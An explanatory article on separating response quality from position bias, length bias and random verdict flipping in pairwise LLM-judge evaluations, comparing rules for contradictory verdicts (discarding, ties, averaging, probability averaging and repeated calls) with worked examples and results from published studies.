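# Separating response quality from position bias, length bias and random flipping in pairwise LLM judgements

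## Pairwise judging and the four outcomes of two orders

A pairwise LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads a question and two responses and names the better response. Developers turned to such judges because most chatbot responses can't be checked against a single correct answer, and human raters are slow and expensive. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this format from pointwise evaluation, in which the model scores each response alone, and listwise evaluation, in which it ranks a whole set. In the survey's example of a pairwise task, a judge receives two summaries of one news article and decides which is more coherent or informative.

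The wording of the prompt also affects the verdict. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) therefore treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge.

A judge's verdicts over many questions give a win rate. If a judge picks one model's answer on 120 out of 200 questions, that model has a win rate of 60% against its rival. Researchers use win rates to compare training methods, and public leaderboards use judges to help rank models. Developers also use individual verdicts as preference labels, which record that one response beat another, to train further models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) and *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) both name rankings and training among the main uses of verdicts. A systematic bias in the judge affects all of these uses.

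### Three disturbances

Suppose a shop manager has two draft replies to an angry customer and asks a judge which is better. A judge with position bias picks the draft she pasted in first, and when she swaps the order, it picks the other draft because that one now comes first. Length bias would lead the judge to prefer a draft that makes the same apology three times to one that makes it once. With random flipping, the judge gives the opposite verdict when the manager submits exactly the same prompt again.

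Researchers have observed all three. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called GPT-3.5 twice on each opening question of their benchmark to get two similar answers, then had three models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of the pairs, favoured the first answer on 30.0% and favoured the second on 5.0%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 23.8% and favoured the first answer on 75.0%. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart, but the problem persisted after 2023. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), changing the order changed the winner for 55.4% of all pairs.

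To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and placed the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. Length bias is much harder to measure in ordinary use, because longer answers there often do contain more information.

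Random flipping persists even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt five times at that setting, asking it to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Two runs agreed about 97% of the time. With GPT-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 0.7, agreement was about 78%. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their question, but he also shuffled the order of the responses between repeats, so that figure mixes chance with position. Random flipping, where a judge changes its verdict on an identical prompt, is a different fault from position bias, where a judge favours the response in a particular position, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) lists them separately.

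One verdict on one pair cannot separate these effects from quality. If the judge picks the first response, it may have found that response better, or it may pick whichever response comes first. Zheng and colleagues describe two remedies. An evaluator can assign the slots at random, which evens out the advantage of position over a large set but still leaves only one verdict per pair. Or the evaluator can call the judge twice, swapping the order for the second call. The two calls make a *swap pair*, which consists of two verdicts on the same two responses from prompts that differ only in the order.

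### The outcome table

Let c be the response that human raters preferred and r the other one. Assume the judge cannot declare a tie. Wei and colleagues deleted that option from their prompts to force a choice. Each swap pair then has one of four outcomes, each named by two letters. The first letter is the response the judge picks when c is shown first, and the second is the response it picks when c is shown second.

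- **cc**: the judge picks c both times.
- **rr**: the judge picks r both times.
- **cr**: the judge picks c when c is first and r when r is first, so it picks the first slot both times.
- **rc**: the judge picks r when r is second and c when c is second, so it picks the second slot both times.

The outcomes cc and rr are *agreeing verdicts*, and cr and rc are *contradictory verdicts*. Here are the four outcomes for an invented judge on 100 pairs:

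| | c second, judge picks c | c second, judge picks r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c first, judge picks c** | cc: 54 | cr: 21 | 75 |
| **c first, judge picks r** | rc: 9 | rr: 16 | 25 |
| **Total** | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Write P(cc) for the share of pairs with outcome cc, here 0.54, and likewise for the others. The judge's accuracy with c first, A1, is the total of the top row. Its accuracy with c second, A2, is the total of the left column:

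A1 = P(cc) + P(cr) = 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75

A2 = P(cc) + P(rc) = 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63

An evaluator who always put c first would report a judge that is right three times in four. One who always put c second would report 63%, for the same judge on the same pairs. Position bias (PB) is the difference between the two accuracies. P(cc) appears in both, so it drops out:

PB = A1 − A2 = P(cr) − P(rc) = 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12

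A positive value means the judge leans towards the first slot, and a negative value means it leans towards the second. The subtraction uses only the four outcome counts, so it requires no assumptions about how the judge works, why it chose as it did, or how its errors are distributed. Wei and colleagues define PB as this difference in accuracy and apply it after correcting both accuracies for chance flips. In their appendix, they argue that for a judge that leans towards the first slot, the rc outcomes are probably chance flips that the correction will remove, which leaves PB equal to P(cr) alone. The identity above does not need this assumption about the judge.

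Their measurements also support treating model and prompt as one unit. With GPT-4o on the Reddit summaries, PB was +0.022 under one prompt and −0.154 under another. It was +0.108 under a third prompt, which explicitly included an instruction to avoid any bias based on position.

### Why position bias needs no human labels

The value of PB does not depend on human preference, even though its definition refers to c, and so to that preference. If the human rater had preferred the other response in a pair, the labels c and r would swap. If the judge chose the first slot both times, the outcome would still be cr. An rc outcome would likewise stay rc. Only the agreeing outcomes would change, cc becoming rr and rr becoming cc, and PB uses neither.

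In the invented example, reversing every human label would give 16 pairs of cc and 54 of rr. A1 would fall to 0.37 and A2 to 0.25, so the judge would look very inaccurate, but the difference would still be 0.12. The argument holds for each pair separately, so the difference also stays the same if only some labels are wrong. An evaluator without labels can call either response in a pair c and get the same PB.

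Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured judges in this way without human labels. Four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles at matched length, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders, giving 1,200 swap pairs per judge. They ran everything twice, once with the article before the two summaries in the prompt and once with it after. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, in per cent. Subtraction gives PB, and addition gives the last column.

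| Judge and layout | First slot twice (cr) | Second slot twice (rc) | PB | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 52.25 | 1.00 | +51.25 | 53.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 7.17 | 25.50 | −18.33 | 32.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 19.25 | 5.92 | +13.33 | 25.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 11.33 | 12.33 | −1.00 | 23.67 |

Moving the article alone changed DeepSeek-V3.1's strong preference for the first slot into a clear preference for the second. These figures don't measure how often either judge was right, which requires labels.

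### Strict accuracy, averaged accuracy and coverage

Two measures of accuracy combine both orders, and they differ only in the credit they give for contradictory verdicts. *Strict accuracy*, which Wei and colleagues call Acc_both, counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks c in both orders. It is P(cc), or 0.54 in the example. *Averaged accuracy* is the mean of A1 and A2:

(A1 + A2) / 2 = P(cc) + ½ [P(cr) + P(rc)] = 0.54 + 0.15 = 0.69

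Averaged accuracy gives every contradictory pair half a point, because the judge was right in exactly one of the two orders. Wei and colleagues define Acc_random, which scores one of the two verdicts, chosen at random for each pair. Its expected value equals the averaged accuracy.

*Coverage* is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts agree, whether they are right or wrong: P(cc) + P(rr) = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. Like PB, it can be computed without labels, because swapping cc and rr does not change their sum.

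A judge that always picks the first slot and a judge that tosses a fair coin each time both have an averaged accuracy of 0.50, but they differ on the other measures. The first-slot judge has an A1 of 1 and an A2 of 0, so its PB is 1 and its strict accuracy and coverage are both 0. The coin-tossing judge puts about a quarter of the pairs in each cell, so its PB is 0, its strict accuracy is 0.25 and its coverage is 0.50.

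Averaged accuracy exceeds strict accuracy by half the share of contradictory pairs, so the whole table can be rebuilt from three published numbers: the two accuracies and PB. Twice the gap between the accuracies is P(cr) + P(rc), and PB is P(cr) − P(rc). In the example, the gap is 0.15, so the contradictory share is 0.30. PB is 0.12, so P(cr) is (0.30 + 0.12)/2 = 0.21 and P(rc) is (0.30 − 0.12)/2 = 0.09.

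The same arithmetic on two of the GPT-4o judges of Wei and colleagues turns up something that their accuracies hide. Under a prompt by Rafailov and colleagues, strict accuracy was 0.667, Acc_random 0.737 and PB +0.022. Under a prompt by Guo and colleagues the figures were 0.655, 0.733 and −0.140. By either accuracy the two judges are almost equal, and both contradict themselves on roughly 15% of pairs. But the first judge's contradictions divide into about 8% cr and 6% rc, while nearly all of the second's are rc. (These reconstructions are good to a few percentage points at best, since Acc_random includes a random draw and the published PB is corrected for flips.)

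### What cancels inside position bias

The Rafailov prompt shows the main weakness of PB as a summary, which is that opposite leanings on different pairs cancel. A pair on which the judge picks the first slot twice raises PB, and a pair on which it picks the second slot twice lowers it. In the invented example, 30 pairs have contradictory verdicts, but the 9 rc pairs offset 9 of the 21 cr pairs, so PB reflects only the remaining 12. If the 30 had split evenly, PB would have been zero and coverage would still have been 0.70.

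GPT-OSS-120b came close to that when the summaries came before the article. It contradicted itself on almost a quarter of the pairs, even though its PB of −1 percentage point suggests that order did not affect its verdicts. When the article came first, it contradicted itself on nearly the same share of pairs, but its PB was 13 points.

How many contradictions cancel out in PB depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives counts for three models on a standard collection of summaries. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one, so PB captures practically all of its contradictions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38, so subtracting them leaves only 30 of the 106 contradictions.

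The size of PB can therefore never exceed the share of contradictory pairs, but it can be much smaller, so a small PB does not show that contradictions are rare. The position score used by Mikhailov and colleagues has the same limitation. It counts each verdict for the first slot as +1 and each verdict for the second as −1, then averages over both orders. Where ties are impossible, this score equals PB. Their benchmark allows ties, so verdicts can also change into or out of a tie, and the four-cell table no longer covers every case. DeepSeek-V3 scored +0.01, with 3.9% of decisions going to the first slot twice and 4.0% to the second slot twice, but it kept its verdict after the swap only 78.0% of the time.

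## The case for keeping only verdicts that agree

If a judge contradicts itself when the two responses are shown in the opposite order, its verdicts cannot both be right, and the cautious policy is to accept neither. Zheng and colleagues adopted this policy in 2023 for MT-Bench, their benchmark of 80 two-turn questions. A response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

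They were cautious because even GPT-4 contradicted itself on 35% of the pairs in their position test. They also tried changing the prompt. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency from 23.8% to 56.2%, so part of its apparent preference for the first slot was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Adding three worked examples raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human raters stayed about the same. Those models are now outdated, but *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) still describes testing judges in both orders as standard.

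### Three rules for contradictory verdicts

An evaluator who trusts only agreeing verdicts still has to decide whether to drop the other pairs, count them as failures or call them ties. The table applies each rule to the invented judge from the previous section, which had 54 cc pairs, 16 rr pairs and 30 pairs with contradictory verdicts. The last column gives the expected result for a judge whose every verdict is a fair coin toss.

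| Rule | What the evaluator reports | Invented judge | Coin-tossing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | P(cc) / [P(cc) + P(rr)] | 54/70 = 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Count as failures | P(cc) | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Call ties | wins for c, wins for r, ties | 54, 16, 30 | 25, 25, 50 |

Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, drop pairs on which the judge's verdicts contradict each other. Their judge predicts which of two proposed changes to a machine-learning program will improve it, and they call its accuracy on the remaining pairs *selective accuracy*. This should be reported with coverage, the share of pairs kept, because a judge that agreed with itself on only one easy pair could score 100%. Counting contradictions as failures gives strict accuracy. The tie rule doesn't specify how much a tie is worth, but counting each as half a point gives averaged accuracy.

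The choice of rule can change how judges compare. Zheng and colleagues checked three judges against about 3,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous chatbots. With contradictions counted as ties, GPT-4 matched the human vote 64% of the time, GPT-3.5 54% and Claude 53%. With all ties removed, the figures were 87%, 83% and 84%. The figures rise partly because chance agreement goes from 33% to 50% and the second calculation also leaves out ties that the humans declared. But the judges end up close together, and now differ mainly in how many votes remain, with 1,944 for GPT-4 and 1,475 for Claude. The best support for the filter in these data is that a judge that often contradicts itself can still be nearly as good as a better one on the pairs where its verdict survives the swap.

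The choice of rule reverses a finding in *JudgeProfile* (2026), in which 19 judges compared responses overall and on 87 separate attributes. A judge's attribute reading counted as stable only if it held in both orders, and stable readings covered between 27% and 64% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Judges agree with one another more on attributes than on overall preference when only the comparisons that both judges in a pair resolved are counted, but they agree more on overall preference when abstentions are kept as a third category, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.491 against 0.425 for the stable attributes.

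### Why agreement removes the effect of position

The argument for the filter is clearest in terms of odds. If a judge picks c with probability p, the odds of c are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are zero when the chance is even and positive when c is the more likely choice.

Take one pair of responses. Suppose the log-odds of choosing c are s + k when c comes first and s − k when c comes second. Here s is the judge's leaning towards c because of what the responses contain, and k is the pull of the first slot. Suppose also that the two verdicts are independent given the pair, meaning that whatever chance does to one call has no bearing on the other. The probability of cc is then the product of two probabilities, and so is the probability of rr. Dividing one by the other multiplies the odds:

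P(cc) / P(rr) = e^(s + k) × e^(s − k) = e^(2s)

Among agreeing verdicts, then, the log-odds of c are 2s, because the position term cancels and the signal doubles. The evaluator doesn't need human labels or an estimate of k, and k can differ from pair to pair.

Contradictory verdicts give the opposite result:

P(cr) / P(rc) = e^(s + k) / e^(s − k) = e^(2k)

This time s cancels. Whether the judge picked the first slot twice or the second slot twice depends on position bias and is no evidence of which response the judge leaned towards. Under these assumptions, an evaluator who discards a pair of contradictory verdicts loses no evidence about which response is better.

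Suppose a judge has an A1 of 0.80 and an A2 of 0.60 on every pair. Its four outcomes are:

P(cc) = 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

P(rr) = 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

P(cr) = 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32

P(rc) = 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

Coverage is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, and accuracy among agreeing verdicts is 0.48/0.56 = 0.857, almost 16 percentage points above the averaged accuracy of 0.70. To get this higher accuracy, the evaluator gives up 44% of the pairs.

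Very little of that gain comes from removing position bias. The odds of a correct verdict in the two orders are 4 and 1.5, so e^(2s) is 6 and s is about 0.90. With k set to zero, this judge would be right 71% of the time on a single reading, one point better than the average of the two orders. The other 15 points come from requiring two independent verdicts to agree, so the gain depends heavily on the independence assumption.

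### How much of the gain survives in practice

Some judges return the same verdict every time they receive the same prompt, so they make no random errors for a second verdict to expose. Keeping only verdicts that agree after the responses are swapped still removes the pairs on which position outweighs content, but a judge that misreads the content will make the same mistake in both orders.

Many real verdicts are close to this case. In Yagubyan's 50 shuffled repeats, one judge gave the same verdict every time on 8 of 29 questions, and the other did on 10. Each judge also departed from its majority verdict more than 20% of the time on 8 questions. A second reading can help a lot on those questions but adds almost nothing where the verdict is fixed.

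Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) published figures in *Becoming Experienced Judges* that let us compare the predicted gain with a real one. They ran GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks of questions about images and reported its accuracy on one random order, its coverage and its strict accuracy. Strict accuracy divided by coverage is the accuracy among agreeing verdicts. The last column shows what the doubling rule would predict if every pair had the same s and position had no effect.

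| Benchmark | One random order | Coverage | Strict accuracy | Among agreeing verdicts | Predicted by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 0.629 | 0.801 | 0.529 | 0.660 | 0.742 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 0.808 | 0.863 | 0.747 | 0.866 | 0.947 |

The filter gained about 3 points on one benchmark and 6 on the other, where the rule predicts gains of 11 and 14. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4.1 picked the wrong response in both orders on 27% of all pairs, about twice as often as the rule implies. The two verdicts may still be independent given the pair, but pairs differ, and on some of them the judge strongly favours the worse response. On those pairs s is negative, so doubling it makes an error more likely.

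The filter does better at making results repeatable. Ji and Ding found that requiring agreement cut the spread between repeated runs of their evaluation from 5.1 points to 1.7.

### What doubles along with quality

The term s includes everything about the two responses that affects the verdict regardless of order, not just their quality. If the judge favors long responses, s also has a length term, and that term doubles too. Suppose two responses are equally good and the judge independently picks the longer one 60% of the time in each order. It picks the longer one twice with probability 0.36 and the shorter one twice with probability 0.16. Keeping only agreeing verdicts removes position bias, but the longer response then wins 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of them, which makes length bias look stronger.

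Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, describe the same danger for panels of several judges, which they call "correlation collapse". Models with similar training can share a bias, so a nearly unanimous panel can look trustworthy when its judges are all wrong in the same way. Their risk score uses three warning signs: sensitivity to changes such as a swapped order, an unclear overall preference in the panel, and a mismatch between one judge's confidence and what the other judges' verdicts imply. On Chatbot Arena questions, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time. On the half of the questions with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best of four simpler scores.

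The same arithmetic inflates win rates. A model with a 60% chance of winning each comparison wins 69% of the verdicts that agree. A chance of 55% becomes 60%, 70% becomes 84%, and 80% becomes 94%. The better model still comes out ahead, but its win rate overstates how much better it is. The distortion also depends on the judge. If a judge repeats itself exactly, ignores position and prefers one model on 60 of 100 pairs, the win rate is 60% with or without the filter. Two judges with the same average preference can therefore produce win rates of 60% and 69% only because one is more random.

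### Which pairs survive

The calculations so far have treated all pairs alike, but the two verdicts are more likely to agree when one response is clearly better. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of the pairs. For GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were closer in ability, it did so on 67.5%.

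Newer models show the same pattern. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from one model. Gemini-2.5-Pro changed its verdict after the swap on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3% and 43.6%. Developers who use a judge to pick the best of several outputs from one model give it pairs like those in the hard set, so the filter would discard the most verdicts where they need fine distinctions. Accuracy among agreeing verdicts is also measured on easier-than-average pairs, so it gives little evidence of how the judge would do on the pairs left out.

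Dropping contradictory pairs also changes the mix of subjects. In the MT-Bench position test, consistency was 86% on maths and on coding questions, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. MT-Bench has ten questions in each category, so the remaining pairs would be weighted heavily towards maths and coding. Yet GPT-4 often misjudged maths answers. In a separate test on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. *J4R* (2025) reports that consistency falls as tasks get harder and is very poor on reasoning, so the high figure for maths may be due more to easy questions than to the subject.

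High or rising coverage also doesn't show that the surviving verdicts are right. Ji and Ding tested their judge at different stages of a long series of program changes. Early on, it gave agreeing verdicts on 76% of pairs, and 82.8% of those were right. Once three or more successful changes had accumulated, coverage rose to 85%, but only 56.9% of the agreeing verdicts were right, not far above guessing.

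### Scoring judges by agreement

Benchmarks that test judges often count contradictions as failures. *JudgeBench* (2024) has 350 pairs in which only one response is objectively correct. A judge that picks the correct response in one order and calls a tie in the other still gets credit, but two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as wrong. The stated reason is that such a judge is guessing or cannot reliably tell the responses apart. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest effort setting and with a more elaborate prompt.

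*JudgeBench* compares these scores with a random baseline of 50% and describes GPT-4o's result as no better than guessing. Under the benchmark's rule, though, a judge that chose at random, independently in each order, would score 25%. A guessing judge would reach 50% only if it picked the same response in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 40.9%, could therefore have some skill and a strong position bias.

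In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the same rule part of training. They trained judges by reinforcement learning and put both orders of each pair into the same batch. The judge got a reward of 1 only if it chose the better response in both orders, so contradictory verdicts got no more reward than two wrong ones. Their 70-billion-parameter judge scored 60.0% on *JudgeBench*, up from 48.6% for the model they started from, though the reward was only one part of the training. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 68.9%.

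Feng and colleagues go further and use agreement to score judges without any labels. They tested thirteen models against two benchmarks with known answers. The rate of changed verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on the adversarial part of LLMBar and 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench 2. A full run takes 19,500 judgements and costs less than $7. They estimate that the same work by human experts would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days. The correlation is useful for choosing among general-purpose models, because the weaker ones tend to be both less accurate and less consistent. But the method would not detect a judge that always picks the longer response, since that judge would get a perfect score for agreement.

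Contradictory verdicts can also be used to choose which pairs to judge again. Jwa and colleagues accept agreeing verdicts and send only contradictory pairs to a second round, in which the model writes new instructions for each pair and revises its general guidance as it goes. On Multimodal RewardBench, this raised strict accuracy from 0.747 to 0.808, at 3.9 times the cost of the plain judge. Coverage rose from 0.863 to 0.947 while accuracy among agreeing verdicts fell slightly, from 0.866 to 0.853, so the whole improvement came from resolving more pairs. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy among agreeing verdicts rose from 0.660 to 0.689.

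### Filtering preference labels

A wrong label in training data teaches the model the wrong lesson, which is a good reason to keep only verdicts that agree in both orders. *FinTrace* (2026) used a single order. To build training pairs for financial tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each model-generated attempt with a reference solution, in one randomly chosen order, and the pair went into the training set only if the reference won. Randomising the order does not make any individual label more reliable. With the judge from the worked example, 70% of pairs would pass this test. The judge would pick the reference in both orders for 48% of all pairs, and the other 22% would be contradictory pairs that happened to be shown in the order that favours the reference. Reversing the order would therefore change nearly a third of the accepted labels.

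Requiring agreement would remove those 22 points, but it would also leave fewer close comparisons. *TUR-DPO* (2026) describes a method that deliberately selects them. Its judge ranks four candidate answers with the sides flipped. Each training pair then combines the top answer with one that is almost as likely under the model being trained, because such pairs are more informative near the decision boundary. The method keeps ties and uncertain pairs but gives them a lower weight.

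## The case for averaging the two orders

An evaluator who averages the two orders keeps the contradictory pairs and counts each pair as half a win for each response. One argument for averaging is that an evaluator who discards a contradictory pair has still paid for two calls. In Zarei and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, discarding these pairs would waste almost 1,300 of 2,400 calls.

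The stronger argument is that judges give contradictory verdicts most often on close pairs, for which half a win each is a fair score. *Pair Difficulty Matters* examines how this affects rankings, using six judges, 200 school texts that teachers had ranked for readability and a set of graded student essays. Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders for 22% of the text pairs, and for 46% of those furthest apart in the teachers' ranking. When its verdicts differed, they always favoured the first slot. Yet the ranking built from its verdicts correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.676, almost the same as the 0.691 for GPT-5.4-nano, which picked the same text in both orders for 78% of pairs.

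The paper's explanation uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and makes the log-odds that one text beats another equal to the difference in their strengths. Reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood, the measure of how well the model fits the data, by exactly that difference. On a close pair the change is almost zero, so an unreliable verdict does little harm to the ranking. Close pairs still add some noise. Removing essay pairs with equal human grades raised the correlation for all six judges, by 0.01 to 0.06.

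### Two identities

Let c now be the response from the system under test and r the response from its rival. A1 and A2 are then the system's win rates when its response comes first and second. Adding them counts cc twice and each kind of contradiction once:

A1 + A2 = 2P(cc) + P(cr) + P(rc)

The four shares add up to 1, so P(cr) + P(rc) can be replaced by 1 − P(cc) − P(rr). That gives the first identity:

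P(cc) − P(rr) = A1 + A2 − 1

For the invented judge, both sides are 0.38. The left side is positive when the system wins most of the agreeing verdicts, and the right side is positive when its averaged share is above one half. Discarding and averaging therefore always give the same winner between two systems if the judge has to choose a response on every call, whatever its biases, because contradictory pairs can change only the margin.

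The second identity gives the size of that change. Write a for the averaged share and C for coverage. Then P(cc) − P(rr) is 2a − 1, and P(cc) + P(rr) is C. Adding these and halving the result gives P(cc) = C/2 + (a − ½), and dividing by C gives the share won among agreeing verdicts:

P(cc) / C = ½ + (a − ½) / C

Discarding pairs where the two orders disagree divides the system's lead over 0.50 by the coverage. The invented judge has an averaged share of 0.69 and a coverage of 0.70, so the lead rises from 0.19 to 0.27 and the share becomes 0.77. If coverage were one half, the lead would double.

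### How a ranking can reverse

When several systems each face the same baseline, coverage can differ from one system to the next, and so can the stretch. Here are two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in both orders | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Loses in both orders | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Contradictory verdicts | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Coverage | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Averaged share | 0.60 | 0.58 |
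| Share among agreeing verdicts | 0.611 | 0.66 |

Both systems beat the baseline under either rule, as the first identity implies. But A ranks above B after averaging and below B after discarding. Discarding also scores the systems on different sets of questions, because it keeps 90% of the questions for A and 50% for B.

Which ranking is better depends on why B has so many contradictions. Suppose that on every question the judge independently picks B's response with probability 0.66 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. Multiplying these probabilities gives exactly the outcomes in the table. B would win 58% of single comparisons if the position term in the previous section's log-odds model were zero. Averaging also gives 58%, but the filter inflates B's win rate to 66%.

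Suppose instead that the judge chooses by position alone on half the questions and ignores position on the rest, where it prefers B 66% of the time. If B is equally good on both halves, 66% is the better estimate and averaging gives too low a figure. The two cases can produce the same four outcome counts, but an evaluator could tell them apart by repeating identical prompts, since the verdicts would vary in the first case and stay fixed in the second.

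### What the second call buys

Averaging one-word verdicts from both orders does not make a judge more accurate, on average, than a single verdict in a random order, but it does reduce sampling error. If a system's true averaged share is a, a single verdict has a variance of a(1 − a). Scoring both orders lowers this by a quarter of the contradictory share, because contradictory verdicts earn half a point instead of counting as a full win or loss at random.

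For the invented judge, averaging the two orders reduces the variance from 0.214 to 0.139. On 100 questions, the standard error of the win rate falls from 4.6 to 3.7 percentage points. If more questions are available, an evaluator can use the same 200 calls to judge 200 questions in one random order each, which reduces the standard error to 3.3 points. Judging both orders makes most sense when questions are scarce, or when the evaluator needs to know which pairs are unstable.

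To be more accurate than the average of the two orders, an evaluator has to find out which response the judge leans towards on the contradictory pairs. If these pairs make up a share K of the total and the evaluator resolves a fraction f of them correctly, accuracy rises by K(f − ½). Guessing gives f = ½ and no gain. The information can come from the judge's probabilities or from more calls to the judge.

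### Averaging probabilities instead of verdicts

Before a language model writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, including the labels of the two responses. A one-word verdict shows only which label had the higher probability. Suppose the judge gives c a probability of 0.90 when c comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The verdicts contradict each other, but the average probability is 0.65, so the judge leans towards c overall.

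In the log-odds model, this average is above one half exactly when s, the judge's leaning because of content, is positive. This is because the probability of picking c in the first order has log-odds s + k, while the probability of picking r in the second has log-odds k − s. The first probability is larger whenever s is positive, whatever the value of k, so position bias can shrink the lead in the average but can't reverse it.

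In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much accuracy improves when the two orders' probabilities are combined before a verdict is chosen. Llama-3.1-8B judged 2,985 pairs from RewardBench in both orders, writing a short explanation each time before choosing "better", "equal" or "worse". Reducing each order to its most likely verdict and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7%, with a tie counted as half a point. Combining the probabilities first gave 73.1%. On MT-Bench pairs where the human raters were unanimous, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 78.1%. The two methods give the same accuracy on pairs where the orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs where they disagreed.

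The gain was much smaller for GPT-4o, a stronger judge. With two options, averaging probabilities raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 88.4% to 88.6% when it explained itself first, and from 89.7% to 90.5% when it didn't. Written reasoning pushes the final probabilities towards 0 or 1, so averaging them adds little. For Llama, combining the two orders first and then naming a winner raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because it replaced many ties with firm choices. Averaging the expected verdicts and leaving the result as a number kept accuracy at 73.2% and reduced the squared error to 0.207.

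Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use a similar rule for judges that can declare a tie. They add the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss across the two orders and choose the outcome with the largest total. The baseline they compared against recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, their framework, which also includes a second way to break ties, cut the share of response groups with inconsistent rankings from 15.22% to 4.40%. Part of that fall is expected, because they count a group as inconsistent if A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie, and a method that declares fewer ties produces fewer such cases.

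Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *CalibraEval* that excluding contradictory pairs or calling them ties "may lead to a loss of evaluative information". They instead learn a correction for the judge's probabilities, without using human labels. They show the judge each pair in its original form, with the positions swapped and with the labels A and B swapped, then look for a function that makes the corrected probabilities consistent. The function may stretch or compress the probabilities but never reverse their order. A function that turned every probability into 0.5 would be perfectly consistent but useless, so an extra term favours functions that keep the two responses apart.

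Probabilities help only if they reflect real uncertainty. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes models that judged which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. On about 75% of the tied pairs, the model preferred a different document in each order, with confidence above 0.95 both times. Averaging a document's probability across the two orders then gives a value between 0.475 and 0.525, so the winner depends on a small difference in confidence between two contradictory verdicts.

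### Spending more calls on unstable pairs

Repeated calls can reveal the same leaning when the probabilities are unavailable. Suppose a judge picks c 99% of the time when c comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. One call in each order will usually give contradictory verdicts. But over twelve calls in each order, c will get about 14 of the 24 votes on average.

Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, found a way to get most of this benefit without making all 24 calls. They ask the judge once in each order and stop if the verdicts agree. If the verdicts are tied, they keep asking in both orders until one response has a majority or the total reaches 24 calls. The method relies on the fact that, for all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, the judge gave the same answer all twelve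 times in at least one order. They attribute this to position and content favouring the same response in that order and different responses in the other. The first vote to change in the other order therefore usually shows which response will win.

The experiments tested three unnamed models on 1,449 pairs of search results and on four sets of preference data with 654 to 1,003 pairs each. Early stopping matched the accuracy of the full 24 calls with 81% fewer calls on average. On the preference data, the three models needed an average of 3.6, 3.3 and 9.4 calls per pair.

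A second version also asks the judge how confident it is. The researchers used 10% of the pairs to learn how confidence relates to g, the gap between the two responses' shares of the votes, and then limited each pair to 12(1 − g) + 1 rounds. For example, a predicted gap of 0.5 allows up to seven rounds. This cut the number of calls by 87% but slightly lowered accuracy. Both versions were clearly more accurate than a single call in each order.

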